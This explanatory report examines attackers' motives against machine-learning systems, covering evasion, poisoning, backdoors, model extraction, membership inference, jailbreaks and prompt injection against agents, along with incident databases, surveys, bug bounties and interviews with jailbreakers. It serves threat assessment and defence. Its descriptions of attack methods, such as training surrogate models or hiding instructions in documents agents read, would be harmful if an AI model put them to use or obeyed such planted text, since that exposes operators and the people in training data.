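# Why attackers target machine-learning systems, and how their motives shape threat assessment

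## What is an attacker's motive, and how does it differ from a technical goal?

Machine-learning systems learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They filter email, read cheques, recognise faces and run chatbots, and people attack them for many of the same reasons they attack other software. Some attackers want money, some want other hackers to admire them, and some want to find out something that a neighbour or employee has kept private.

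An attacker's motive is what they ultimately hope to gain. Their technical goal is the effect they want to have on the system in order to gain it, such as a wrong output, an outage, or a leak. A blackmailer and a jealous ex-husband may want the same leak for different reasons, and the blackmailer may try to cause an outage instead if the leak doesn't pay. The standard classifications describe technical goals in great detail but barely cover motives, so it helps to understand the technical goals first.

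### The system and the attacks on it

The core of the system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, write it as h_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters. A learning algorithm works through a large collection of examples, the training data, and adjusts θ until the function's outputs are close to the right ones. If the task is to detect malicious software, the examples are programs already labelled malicious or harmless. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model computes outputs for new inputs. Most outsiders never work with the parameters or training data directly. They use the model through an interface, such as a chat window or a service that their own software queries, and see only its outputs.

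Evasion is the attack that researchers have studied longest on finished models. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, as when small changes to a stop sign lead a car's vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. In *Security and Privacy of AI*, Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023) give the standard formulation, which is to find the smallest change δ to an input x such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), where C(x) is the model's classification of x. Keeping the change small matters for pictures because a human might notice a big one, but it matters less for malware, which only has to keep working after it is altered.

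Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the model learns the wrong thing. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

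Other attacks extract information. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the answers to work out its parameters or to train a copy that behaves in much the same way, called a surrogate model. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Training lowers the model's error on its training examples, so an unusually low error on a record suggests that it was one of them. Confirming this can be a serious leak by itself, because if everyone in the training data had a certain disease, it reveals that the person had it too.

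In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of someone's record, such as their age, town and job, tries to work out a missing trait. MinnaLearn's online course page *AI security and privacy attacks* describes one method, in which the attacker queries the model with each possible value of the trait and sees which best fits the model's responses. The term also covers working out a trait from other information, such as public posts, when no model was trained on the person's record.

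"Model inversion" can mean two rather different things. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro use it for inferring the sensitive values that went into a model from its output, which is very close to attribute inference. Vassilev and colleagues use it for reconstructing a typical member of a class, such as the sort of face that a face recogniser associates with a given name. Only the first reveals a secret about a particular person, so a claim that "model inversion works" may or may not mean that such secrets are exposed.

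A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer tried to prevent. Jailbreaks are mostly used against chatbots and other generative models, which can write almost anything, so developers add restrictions.

### How researchers describe an attacker

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the interface returns, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attackers, despite their unrealistic level of knowledge, to test the system against the worst case. They call black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interface that ordinary users have. Even black-box attackers know something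 about their target. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, point out that anyone attacking a self-driving car's vision system knows that it processes images of road signs.

Capability is what the attacker can access or change. Some attackers can insert examples into the training data, some can change the model's parameters or source code, and others can plant text in a document that a chatbot will later read. Many can only send queries, which is enough for several of the attacks above.

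The field groups attackers' technical goals into three categories borrowed from general computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. As Papernot and colleagues apply them, an attack on confidentiality exposes the model's internals or its training data, an attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs the attacker chooses, and an attack on availability keeps people from getting meaningful outputs or using the system at all. In their example of a self-driving car, an attacker who makes the car misread a sign and accelerate violates integrity, while one who makes it stop on a motorway and block the traffic behind it violates availability by causing a denial of service. They add privacy as a fourth property for cases where the training data concerns people, such as patients.

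Xiong and colleagues refine the scheme by asking whether the attacker is after one particular system or any system, and whether the attacker needs one specific error or any error. These distinctions are useful, but they don't explain why someone would attack. A spammer who gets past a filter has violated its integrity, whether he is selling pills, spreading rumours before an election or trying to win a bet. Xiong and colleagues do write at one point of an adversary who is "motivated", but the motivation they give is to evade a spam detection system, which is a technical goal because it is only a means to some further end.

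*Spartan Networks* (2018) gives the example of a bank that uses a neural network to read the digits on cheques. An attacker prints cheque paper with patterns that make the network misread the digits. His technical objective is a wrong digit, either any wrong digit or one he picked. The paper separates this from his "operational" objectives and gives two that the same misread digit could serve. He may want to disrupt the bank by forcing its staff to check cheques by hand, or he may want the bank to pay him to stop. An attacker who wants disruption succeeds as soon as the staff start checking. An extortionist has to contact the bank, which gives the bank someone to negotiate with and the police someone to trace.

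NIST's taxonomy, now in its March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, is probably the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary. It classifies attackers' goals and objectives by "the system properties they seek to violate". For predictive models, which sort and score things, the three categories are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The taxonomy uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because machine-learning researchers tend to use that word for leaks about both models and people. A rival firm copying a model and a stalker looking for someone's diagnosis therefore fall into the same category.

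For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth objective, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use. This is closer to a motive than anything else in the taxonomy because it implies that someone wants to do something with the output, but it doesn't specify what. The index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, under all four headings because one technique can serve different goals.

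Leaving motive out is defensible, and Vassilev and colleagues give part of the reason. The techniques for getting round a model's restrictions are often the same whatever the misuse, so one can classify them without knowing the attacker's purpose. Many protections also work regardless of motive. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result, caps the success of membership inference whether the attacker intends blackmail or is merely curious. An engineer choosing a fix may hardly need to consider motive.

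Somebody deciding which fixes to pay for needs to consider attackers' motives. That person is making a threat assessment, a judgement of which attackers are likely to act against the system, how, and with what harm. A threat model isn't enough to settle this. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that a threat model defines a *hypothetical* attacker, who may have no bearing on real attackers. Even a perfectly precise threat model can describe someone who doesn't exist or has no reason to attack the system.

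### Four motives, and what they leave out

Four motives account for most of the attacks discussed below: recognition, preparing a later attack, money, and learning a sensitive attribute. A sensitive attribute is a personal trait, such as political views, religion or sexual orientation, whose exposure can cause serious harm.

Recognition and money are familiar motives from the rest of computer security. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014), a general work not specific to machine learning, lists a reputation as a hacker and financial gain among the personal benefits of an attack. MinnaLearn also mentions the challenge of breaking a system and the standing this can bring among other hackers. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) distinguishes direct financial gain, such as stealing bank passwords, from indirect gain, such as threatening to publish a victim's personal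 information unless the victim pays. It also treats financially motivated attackers as far more typical, a claim that only incident records can test.

One of the four motives, gathering information for a later attack, is a means to some further purpose. An attacker may want recognition or money for its own sake, but someone preparing a later attack must have a reason for that attack. Vassilev and colleagues make the same point about model extraction, which they call "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Preparation is still listed as a motive because a defender often meets the attacker at this stage, long before the final purpose is clear.

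Sensitive attributes are also an awkward category, because the category describes what the attacker learns and leaves open how they will use it. A blackmailer may want to know a person's religion or sexual orientation to make money, a government may want to know it to persecute people, and a relative may simply be curious. There is still good reason to keep this category separate from money, because the worst harm falls on the person the information is about, while the company that runs the model may suffer no noticeable loss.

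The list also omits several motives. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* includes espionage by firms and states, sabotage and terrorism, and MinnaLearn adds political attacks meant to disrupt critical infrastructure or sway public opinion. Some of these are indirectly financial, since a firm that steals a rival's design expects to profit, but a state that wants a military advantage or a saboteur who wants a power station to fail is seeking neither money nor fame. The list also leaves out protest. An artist might alter her own pictures so that any image generator trained on them without permission learns badly from them. Another missing motive is wanting the output itself, as when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to get forbidden instructions he means to follow. Motives can also be mixed, since a hacker can both enjoy the fame and sell the data.

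### One chatbot, four people

Suppose a hospital has trained a chatbot on years of messages between patients and its clinics, and put it on its website to answer questions about appointments, medicines and test results. One month the administrator notices four accounts that have each sent several thousand queries. All four began with ordinary questions, moved on to odd rephrasings, and then tried variations on whatever the chatbot refused to answer. All four have only query access, and in the log they look like the same person.

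One attacker wants to show off with a screenshot of a hospital chatbot recommending something outrageous, so his technical goal is a jailbreak. Once he has the screenshot, he posts it, and the hospital and the public find out within hours.

Another attacker is scouting. She has been recording the system's answers and training a surrogate model on them, and next she will stop sending queries. Papernot and colleagues describe how an attacker can test inputs on such a copy before sending any to the real system. She may come back in a month with a handful of queries that she has reason to think will work, too few to stand out in any log.

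The thief wants patients' messages that he can turn into cash. If he gets any from the chatbot, he will then email the hospital or the patients to demand payment.

The snoop is interested in only one man, a local councillor, and wants to know whether he is gay. She has a message that she believes he once wrote to the sexual health clinic, and she is trying to find out whether it was in the chatbot's training data. This may well fail; MinnaLearn notes that there is limited evidence so far of membership inference happening outside research. If it works, she will tell the councillor's family or his party, so the hospital may never learn that its chatbot was involved.

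NIST's headings place the show-off under misuse enablement and the other three under privacy compromise. This classification is correct but incomplete, because it groups three people whose next moves have nothing in common. It could also include a fifth account, belonging to a tester the hospital hired for red teaming, which means attacking the system to find and report its weaknesses. Her log looks like the others, but her next step is to report to the administrator.

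A limit on the number of queries would slow down all five, and the administrator can impose one without knowing anyone's motive. But the motive matters in deciding what to do afterwards. An administrator who mistakes the scout for a show-off will watch social media for a week, see nothing, and decide that the danger has passed.

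## What is known about why real attackers target AI systems?

Nobody has good figures on why people attack AI systems. There is plenty of research on what attackers could do, much less on what they have done, and hardly any on what they wanted. Researchers do know a fair amount about how real attackers work and which systems they can reach, and this gives some clues about motive.

### The incident records

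In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a database of 32 AI security incidents, some from earlier reports and some they collected themselves. They examined the attackers' targets and goals, what caused the incidents, and what might have prevented them.

Researchers have found that published reports of attacks don't allow a thorough study of motive, because they omit crucial information about the company and its AI application. If readers learn only that someone copied a company's classifier, then as far as they know the culprit could be a rival who wants the product or a fraudster who wants something to practise on. If they also knew that the classifier detected stolen credit cards, they would suspect the fraudster.

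Many of the 32 incidents happened because organisations hadn't followed good practice in security and privacy technology. This makes motive harder to infer, because an easy attack doesn't need a strong motive. Someone who spends three months breaking into a system presumably wants something badly, but anyone might attack a poorly protected one, even out of boredom. The 32 cases also can't show what share of attackers want money, because they are only the ones that happened to reach researchers.

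There are much larger collections. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists nine databases as of July 2026. The OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries, the non-profit AI Incident Database had more than 1,500, and MITRE, a US research organisation, had 31 case studies. The big collections are larger partly because they include cases with no attacker, such as a company using AI unethically. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that 279 incidents had been added to the AI Incident Database since the start of 2025, but that figure covers harm from AI in general.

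The AI Incident Database lets people sort incidents by the attacker's intent. But according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), most reports contain only basic details, and contributors rarely use the finer categories.

Surveying victims may not reveal much about attackers' motives. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, how many times, and what the most severe case was. None of these questions covers the attacker's motives, which many victims probably didn't know.

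### What attackers can reach

The small number of known attacks might mean that few people want to attack AI systems, or that would-be attackers can't get access to them. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. They asked what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with what published attacks require.

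| Attack | What published attacks typically need | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Control of 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | 6.6% let outsiders access their training data; at most about 11% took 10–30% of it from public sources |
| Evasion, white-box | The model's parameters and control of its inputs | 4.1% allowed both |
| Evasion, black-box | Control of inputs, usually with 100–1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 34.6% gave outsiders the basic access; 4.8% set a limit of 100–1,000 queries |
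| Model extraction | Queries and their outputs, usually 100–100,000 of them (25 of 40 papers) | 35.3% gave outsiders the basic access |
| Membership inference | Queries and their outputs | 37.3% allowed both |

Researchers had mostly assumed that attackers have more access than they usually do. Outsiders could typically either query a system and see its outputs (reported by 32.8% of respondents) or do nothing with it (25.1%). Some firms allowed fewer than a hundred queries and others set no limit, but few set a limit in the middle range that researchers tend to study.

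The low number of incidents is therefore weak evidence about motive. Many people might want to steal a firm's model, but if the firm gives them no access, they will have to find another way in or give up. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may be partly why researchers have found so few incidents.

Another possibility is that firms don't notice attacks. The researchers asked respondents how easily they could detect one, but judged the answers useless because they clustered so neatly around the middle of the scale. Perhaps the respondents were guessing.

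The survey has a margin of error of about six percentage points and leans towards Europe and North America. It covers the first half of 2023, and many firms have since deployed AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as email and web browsers. Strangers can try to attack an agent that reads their emails, so outsiders can probably reach more systems now than the survey suggests.

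### Cheap methods

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at how attackers behave when they have access. An attacker who knows a model's parameters can compute a gradient, which shows which small changes to an input will most affect the model's output. Academics often use gradients to craft evasion attacks, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly don't.

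One of their cases is spam on Facebook. A spammer wants to post a pornographic picture that lures people into clicking a link. In a typical academic paper, he would send variations of the picture to a classifier until one got through. Facebook has four layers of defence. The first three check whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. Models that examine the content play their main part only in the fourth. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer caught him. Rapid, repeated queries fail at the first layer, so he may do better to work on making his accounts believable than on altering the picture.

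The other main case concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website, typically to collect passwords. In July 2022, a security company's detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain, each imitating one of the 40 most targeted sites. Researchers went through about half of them before they had 100 that looked like possible deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, and some pages combined several. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, and 20 used cropping. Phishers have used methods like these for decades, and these methods still sometimes work.

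This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If a phisher had used gradients skilfully enough to make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, the sample would not include that page. The researchers also admit that they can't be certain how an attacker made a given page without asking the attacker.

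Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that economics is the main driver of security in practice, for both attackers and defenders. Attackers act when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and defenders try to raise those costs by making attacks take more work or making the consequences of failure worse. In support, they quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said publicly that cybercrime is a business. He thinks building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature is the expensive part of an attack, rather than the mathematical optimisation.

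The use of easy methods does little to show whether most attackers want money, because people with nearly any motive would be expected to choose them. A hacker who wants to impress his friends would, and so would a man who wants to read his ex-wife's messages. Phishing does suggest a financial motive, but that is because of what people usually do with stolen passwords. A blurred logo would work just as well for a spy who wanted one journalist's email.

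One competition gives a better example of motive affecting method. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, and were ranked on successful evasions and the number of queries they used. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors first, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred, they switched to careful manual changes and won with 320 queries, taking the full 42 days. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but needed only 12 days. A criminal would probably have preferred his approach, because it saved time and criminals earn no points for using fewer queries.

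The academic literature doesn't help much to explain why real attackers target AI systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% ran their experiments on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, the areas where criminals are known to be active. Only 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems, and 27% didn't mention costs or economics.

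Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A keyword search will miss a lot, since a journalist writing about someone who fooled a filter may not use either term. But two years earlier the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, and nothing the researchers found comes close to that share.

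In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) still describe documented attacks on working AI systems as relatively few, and say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues and the paper on the 32 incidents for this, so they add no new evidence.

Attacking a model directly has become easier since 2022, when the easy way to defeat an AI system was often to bypass the model. An attacker can now hide instructions in a document and wait for someone's agent to read them, which requires no mathematics. Pustozerova and colleagues list vulnerabilities in products such as GitHub Copilot and Copilot Studio, and describe a growing number of incidents involving agents. A listed vulnerability shows that an attack is possible but doesn't show that any criminal has used it. Still, the 2022 findings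 are now weaker evidence that attackers will leave models alone.

### How investigators infer a motive

Most attackers don't explain themselves, so investigators have to work from what they leave behind.

Some attackers explain their motives in public boasts or manifestos, and researchers have interviewed people who attack language models. These accounts are the most direct evidence available, but attackers have reasons to lie. A thief may claim that he was only exposing a weakness, and someone who tried and failed to sell stolen data may say that he never cared about money. People who agree to interviews are also unlikely to be typical, since blackmailers, for example, have little to gain from talking to researchers.

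What the attacker took is harder to fake. Bank details suggest a financial motive, and one person's medical file suggests an interest in that person. But many attackers copy everything because that is quicker than choosing, and some things, such as a copy of a model, are useful to almost anyone, whether a rival firm, a fraudster or a hobbyist.

How attackers then use what they obtained is usually better evidence of motive, but that use may not appear for months, and by then someone else may be responsible for it. Suppose the thief in the hospital example steals every message and sells them to the woman who wants to know about the councillor. An investigator who starts from the councillor's exposure will conclude that someone broke in to learn his sexual orientation, even though the thief had never heard of him.

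Offers to sell the data are good evidence that the seller wants money, but weaker evidence about the original attack, because sellers exaggerate, recycle old leaks and offer things they don't have. A hacker may also break in for fun and decide to sell the data only after discovering that it is worth something.

Court records are more reliable in some ways, because police can seize computers and read private messages, and lying to a court is risky. But they cover only people who were caught and charged, who are likely to be the careless ones and those in countries that cooperate with investigators. A prosecutor may also need to prove only that the defendant broke in deliberately, not why.

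A decoy system is a fake service that defenders set up to watch people attack it, as the security company Symantec has done. Decoys are especially useful for observing attackers who would never boast or give an interview, but they attract only people who want what they appear to offer. For example, a decoy that appears to offer free access to an expensive model will attract people who want that access, and counting them does not show how many stalkers there are. Skilled attackers may also recognise the decoy and leave.

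Even good evidence from an attack can mislead investigators about the motive. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a possible attacker who strikes a system only because its operator must then file a report, which the attacker hopes will disclose trade secrets. The operator would see some damage but no theft, and would naturally suspect sabotage. The researchers present this as a threat to prepare for and don't claim that anyone has done it.

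### Why the known cases mislead

Suppose that out of 100 attacks on chatbots, 20 are for recognition, 50 are for money, and 30 are to learn a secret about somebody. Suppose also that the public hears about 90% of the attacks for recognition, because the attackers announce them, but only 30% of those for money and 2% of those for secrets. The known cases would then include 18 attacks for recognition, 15 for money, and fewer than one for secrets. Anyone counting them would conclude that about 54% of attacks are for recognition, when the true figure is 20%.

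These numbers are invented, but real reports have the same problem. If *n* is the number of attacks with a given motive and *p* is the chance that such an attack becomes known, that motive's share of the known cases is *np* divided by the sum of *np* over all motives. Nobody knows *p* for any motive. Collecting ten times as many reports in the same way would make the 54% more precise but would not correct its bias.

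The people who report attacks also have interests that can bias their accounts. A company that left a server unprotected would rather blame skilled foreign spies than a bored teenager. Security firms sell protection against the attackers they describe. Governments have rivals to accuse and industries to protect, which matters when reading a US advisory on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These interests don't make the accounts false, but a victim's statement about the attacker's motive is weaker evidence than the logs it is based on.

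Many victims do not report attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead companies to under-report. They contrast this with aviation, where EU rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details, and avoid punishing people who report.

### Do the new reporting schemes record motive?

Better reports would help, and several groups are working on them. The scheme by Bieringer and colleagues is probably the most influential, because ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted it as the basis for a reporting standard. The researchers began by asking twelve experts what they would want in a report, and half said the attacker's intent.

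The scheme has a field called "Attacker's Intent", which records whether there is evidence that a person or entity purposely caused the incident by targeting the system's security. In one example answer, the attacker altered a sample until it passed the AI security check. In another, there was no attack, because a user didn't know that the system hadn't been trained for the case at hand. The field usefully separates attacks from accidents, but it doesn't distinguish an extortionist from a prankster.

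The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, which it describes as "the ultimate goals or motives" behind attacks. Its example is "Communication Compromise", in which the attacker intercepts, alters or impersonates messages between an AI system and its users, but this is a technical goal rather than a motive.

Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts about attacks on agents. They want reports to cover details such as the agent's memory, the tools it used, and who or what started each action, which would help investigators reconstruct an attack and perhaps find the attacker. But to protect privacy, they recommend that standard reports use broad categories and avoid narrative text. Motive would then need its own category, since there would be nowhere else to mention it.

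A simple improvement to incident databases would be to add two fields, one for the suspected motive and one for the evidence behind it. Readers could then tell whether a financial motive was recorded because the attacker demanded payment or because attackers usually want money. The motive field would have to allow "unknown", which would probably be the most common entry at first.

Even a perfect incident form only helps if somebody fills it in. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a break-in doesn't trigger this duty unless it causes harm. Even if the hospital's chatbot counted as high-risk, nobody would have to report the scout who copied its behaviour and went quiet, because she would have caused no such harm yet. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so if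 she waits longer than that before coming back, the record of her first visit may be gone.

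## Why do some people attack models for recognition?

People who attack models for recognition are easier to study than other attackers because they publish what they did. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users filled Twitter and Reddit with screenshots of it producing output the company had tried to prevent. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; published in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025) is based on interviews with 28 people who made such attacks. Many of the 28 enjoyed the attention, but it probably wasn't their main motive.

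### What the 28 said

The researchers held the interviews by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of attacks, then asked each of them to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, students, an artist, a startup founder and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, but only four agreed to talk.

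They used grounded theory, which means building an explanation from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They went through almost 27 hours of recordings and attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, then grouped the labels into 16 categories and looked for connections between them. One of the interviewees joined the research team partway through and helped with the labelling. He knew the subject well, but his involvement meant that one of the people under study was interpreting the others' interviews.

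Inie and colleagues use "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13, and "some" for 4 to 6. Most participants attacked models for fun. Many mentioned curiosity, and many worried about the harm that models might do if nobody exposed their weaknesses. Some attacked models as part of their job or their research on security or language. One said he simply wanted somebody to hire him to attack models.

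When the researchers asked directly about outside rewards, many participants mentioned social credit. They liked contributing something valuable to a discussion, or getting a big response on social media. One recalled that about 100,000 people had seen a tweet in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

The full list of labels includes popularity, challenge and commercial incentives, but a label shows only that the subject came up, not how many people raised it or how much they cared. The findings don't cover popularity or challenge as separate motives, and they mention money mainly as the wages of people who attack models for a living.

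### How much of it is about recognition?

The researchers list curiosity, fun and concern about harm in their abstract, but mention social credit only in their conclusion, after the other three. Giving it less prominence seems about right for the people they interviewed, although there are reasons to think the interviews overstate the role of recognition and others to think they understate it.

The sample probably overstates the importance of recognition. The researchers looked for people who published their attacks, so they were bound to miss anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot and tells nobody. If fun came first even among people who publish their attacks, recognition is presumably less important to everyone else.

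However, admitting to a wish for admiration is a little embarrassing in a way that admitting to having fun is not. The two motives are also hard to separate. One participant, who used to perform improvised comedy, said that publishing an attack and seeing how people responded was all part of the play. The acknowledgements list 26 of the 28 participants by name, so few of them minded being known for what they did.

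Ordinary users also try to jailbreak chatbots. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Just over a quarter, 231 people, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something after it had refused. This broad definition of jailbreaking probably covers many people who only rephrased a question. From a list of possible reasons, 129 people chose exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 chose entertainment, and 120 chose getting specific information, with some choosing more than one.

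The questionnaire didn't offer recognition as an answer. Two people wrote in other reasons, neither related to recognition. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. This is weak evidence against recognition as a motive, because people rarely write in an answer when they can tick a box. But if the sample is at all representative, millions of people in Britain have tried such attacks, and about half of them wanted the output itself. By contrast, one of the 28 interviewees thought that at most a dozen people were actively swapping attacks on Twitter.

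### What the interviews can't show about malicious attackers

Inie and colleagues came to call the activity red teaming, which they define as non-malicious and openly shared. This definition excludes a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam messages and keeps quiet about it. The researchers found no malice among the participants, but their definition had already ruled it out, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview.

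The study can't explain why people use language models for malicious purposes, just as interviews with locksmiths who give public demonstrations couldn't explain why people burgle houses. This is easy to miss because the press release from ITU, the IT University of Copenhagen, opens with a question about malicious users' intentions.

The interviews also took place when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and formal red teams for language models barely existed. Most participants were amateurs attacking models in their own time. There is now much more money in this work, so a similar study today might find that more people do it for pay.

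### How attackers earn recognition

The quickest way to gain recognition is to post a result. Inie and colleagues describe how people published failures within hours whenever a big company released a new model. A few people who collected these examples became so well known that the developers used their collections. Anyone can enjoy a chatbot's ridiculous answer, whereas only a specialist can appreciate most clever attacks on ordinary software. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, so they lost little time if nobody found the result funny.

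Participants were careful to credit whoever came up with each joke. One of them, whose blog post collected many examples, insisted that he hadn't invented most of them and pointed out where the inventors were named. Researchers who publish at conferences have similar customs, and a new attack can earn them a paper as well as praise. That can lead to a job for a student or junior researcher.

Competitions rank attackers explicitly. One of the best known, HackAPrompt, had ten levels of increasing difficulty, and at almost every level contestants had to make a model print the same phrase declaring that it had been beaten. A competition like this shows who is best at a set task, but it's a poor guide to what people attack when they choose their own targets. Inie and colleagues wonder whether the fixed goal influenced how contestants approached the task.

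Companies offer recognition too, usually along with money. OpenAI's bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report security flaws, which OpenAI calls a way to "recognize and reward" them. When the programme began, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 people had signed up, many hoping for a place in its "hall of fame". The average payment was $1,287.50, but most rewards were between $200 and $300. A well-paid engineer might value the listing more than $200, and a student in a poor country might prefer the money, but both would submit the same kind of report.

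Another form of credit is an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) assigns entries to security flaws that outsiders find in its products and promises to credit the people who find them. An entry is useful to someone looking for work because employers can look it up.

OpenAI's bug bounty rewards have grown a great deal. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI has also added a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives larger bonuses to researchers at higher tiers. Because standing in the programme now brings more money, it's even harder to tell whether a participant wants recognition or money.

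*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives some idea of who takes part in such programmes. The AI company Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a defence it had built against jailbreaks. Applicants could describe themselves as newcomers, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as full-time bounty hunters. Most of those recruited had jailbroken models before, and a fair number did this kind of work full time.

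Ordinary jailbreaks, such as getting a chatbot to swear, do best on social media but often earn no money from these programmes. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) explains that OpenAI's public programme for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, as well as problems that are easy to find or already widely known.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks, but privately. It invites selected people to look for a single prompt that defeats a model's safeguards on a whole set of questions about biological dangers. In 2026 it doubled the reward for this from $25,000 to $50,000. The terms of its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* require participants to keep all their prompts and findings confidential, as did those of its 2025 programme.

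Confidentiality is a fairly good way to separate people who attack models for recognition from those who want another reward. Someone who wants an audience has little reason to spend weeks on an attack they can never show anyone, unless being chosen for a confidential programme is prestigious enough. Comparing the people who apply for these programmes with those who enter public competitions would probably reveal more about their motives than asking them.

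### Tay, and pranks in public

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it talked to the public in the style of a teenager. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

Tay was an ideal target for pranksters because it was new, belonged to a famous company, and posted its replies publicly. But the attack is weaker evidence for the recognition motive than it looks. Many of the people involved used anonymous accounts, so they could amuse one another but not build a lasting reputation. Some may have been racists who welcomed a new way to spread their views.

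Tay also shows why the setting matters. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed thought it hardly mattered if someone got a private chatbot to produce something rude that only that user would see. He was more worried about chatbots on social media, because people could trick them into insulting others. Such a prank can hurt the person insulted even if the prankster only wants to make his friends laugh.

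### What recognition-seekers attack

An attacker who wants recognition gains more from a famous target than an obscure one. A new model from a big company will attract this sort of attacker within hours, while a system that an insurer uses to sort claims may never attract one. The hospital chatbot from the earlier example falls somewhere in between. Few people have heard of it, but a hospital giving outrageous medical advice would make a good news story.

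Attackers who want recognition need striking output, which isn't necessarily dangerous. Participants described games such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism, explain how to raise the dead, or plan to turn the world into paper clips. Several doubted that the offensive outputs that made the news were the most harmful ones. They worried more about misinformation, automated hacking, and how easily outsiders could manipulate systems built on language models. A developer who fixed problems in order of publicity would therefore probably fix some less harmful problems before more harmful ones.

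Recognition-seekers also disclose attacks quickly, because they get no credit for an attack nobody hears about and a rival might publish first. This openness helps developers, and it was part of the reason many of the techniques in the study had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the researchers published. But everyone else can read the same posts, and one participant had received a complaint that he was turning jailbreaks into a new craze by publicising them.

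### Who copies a published attack?

A person who posts an attack for admiration can't choose who uses it next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied how players copy attacks in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player protects an imaginary bank account with written instructions to a language model, and tries to get into other players' accounts by sending text. After an attack, the target can see exactly what the attacker sent and whether it worked.

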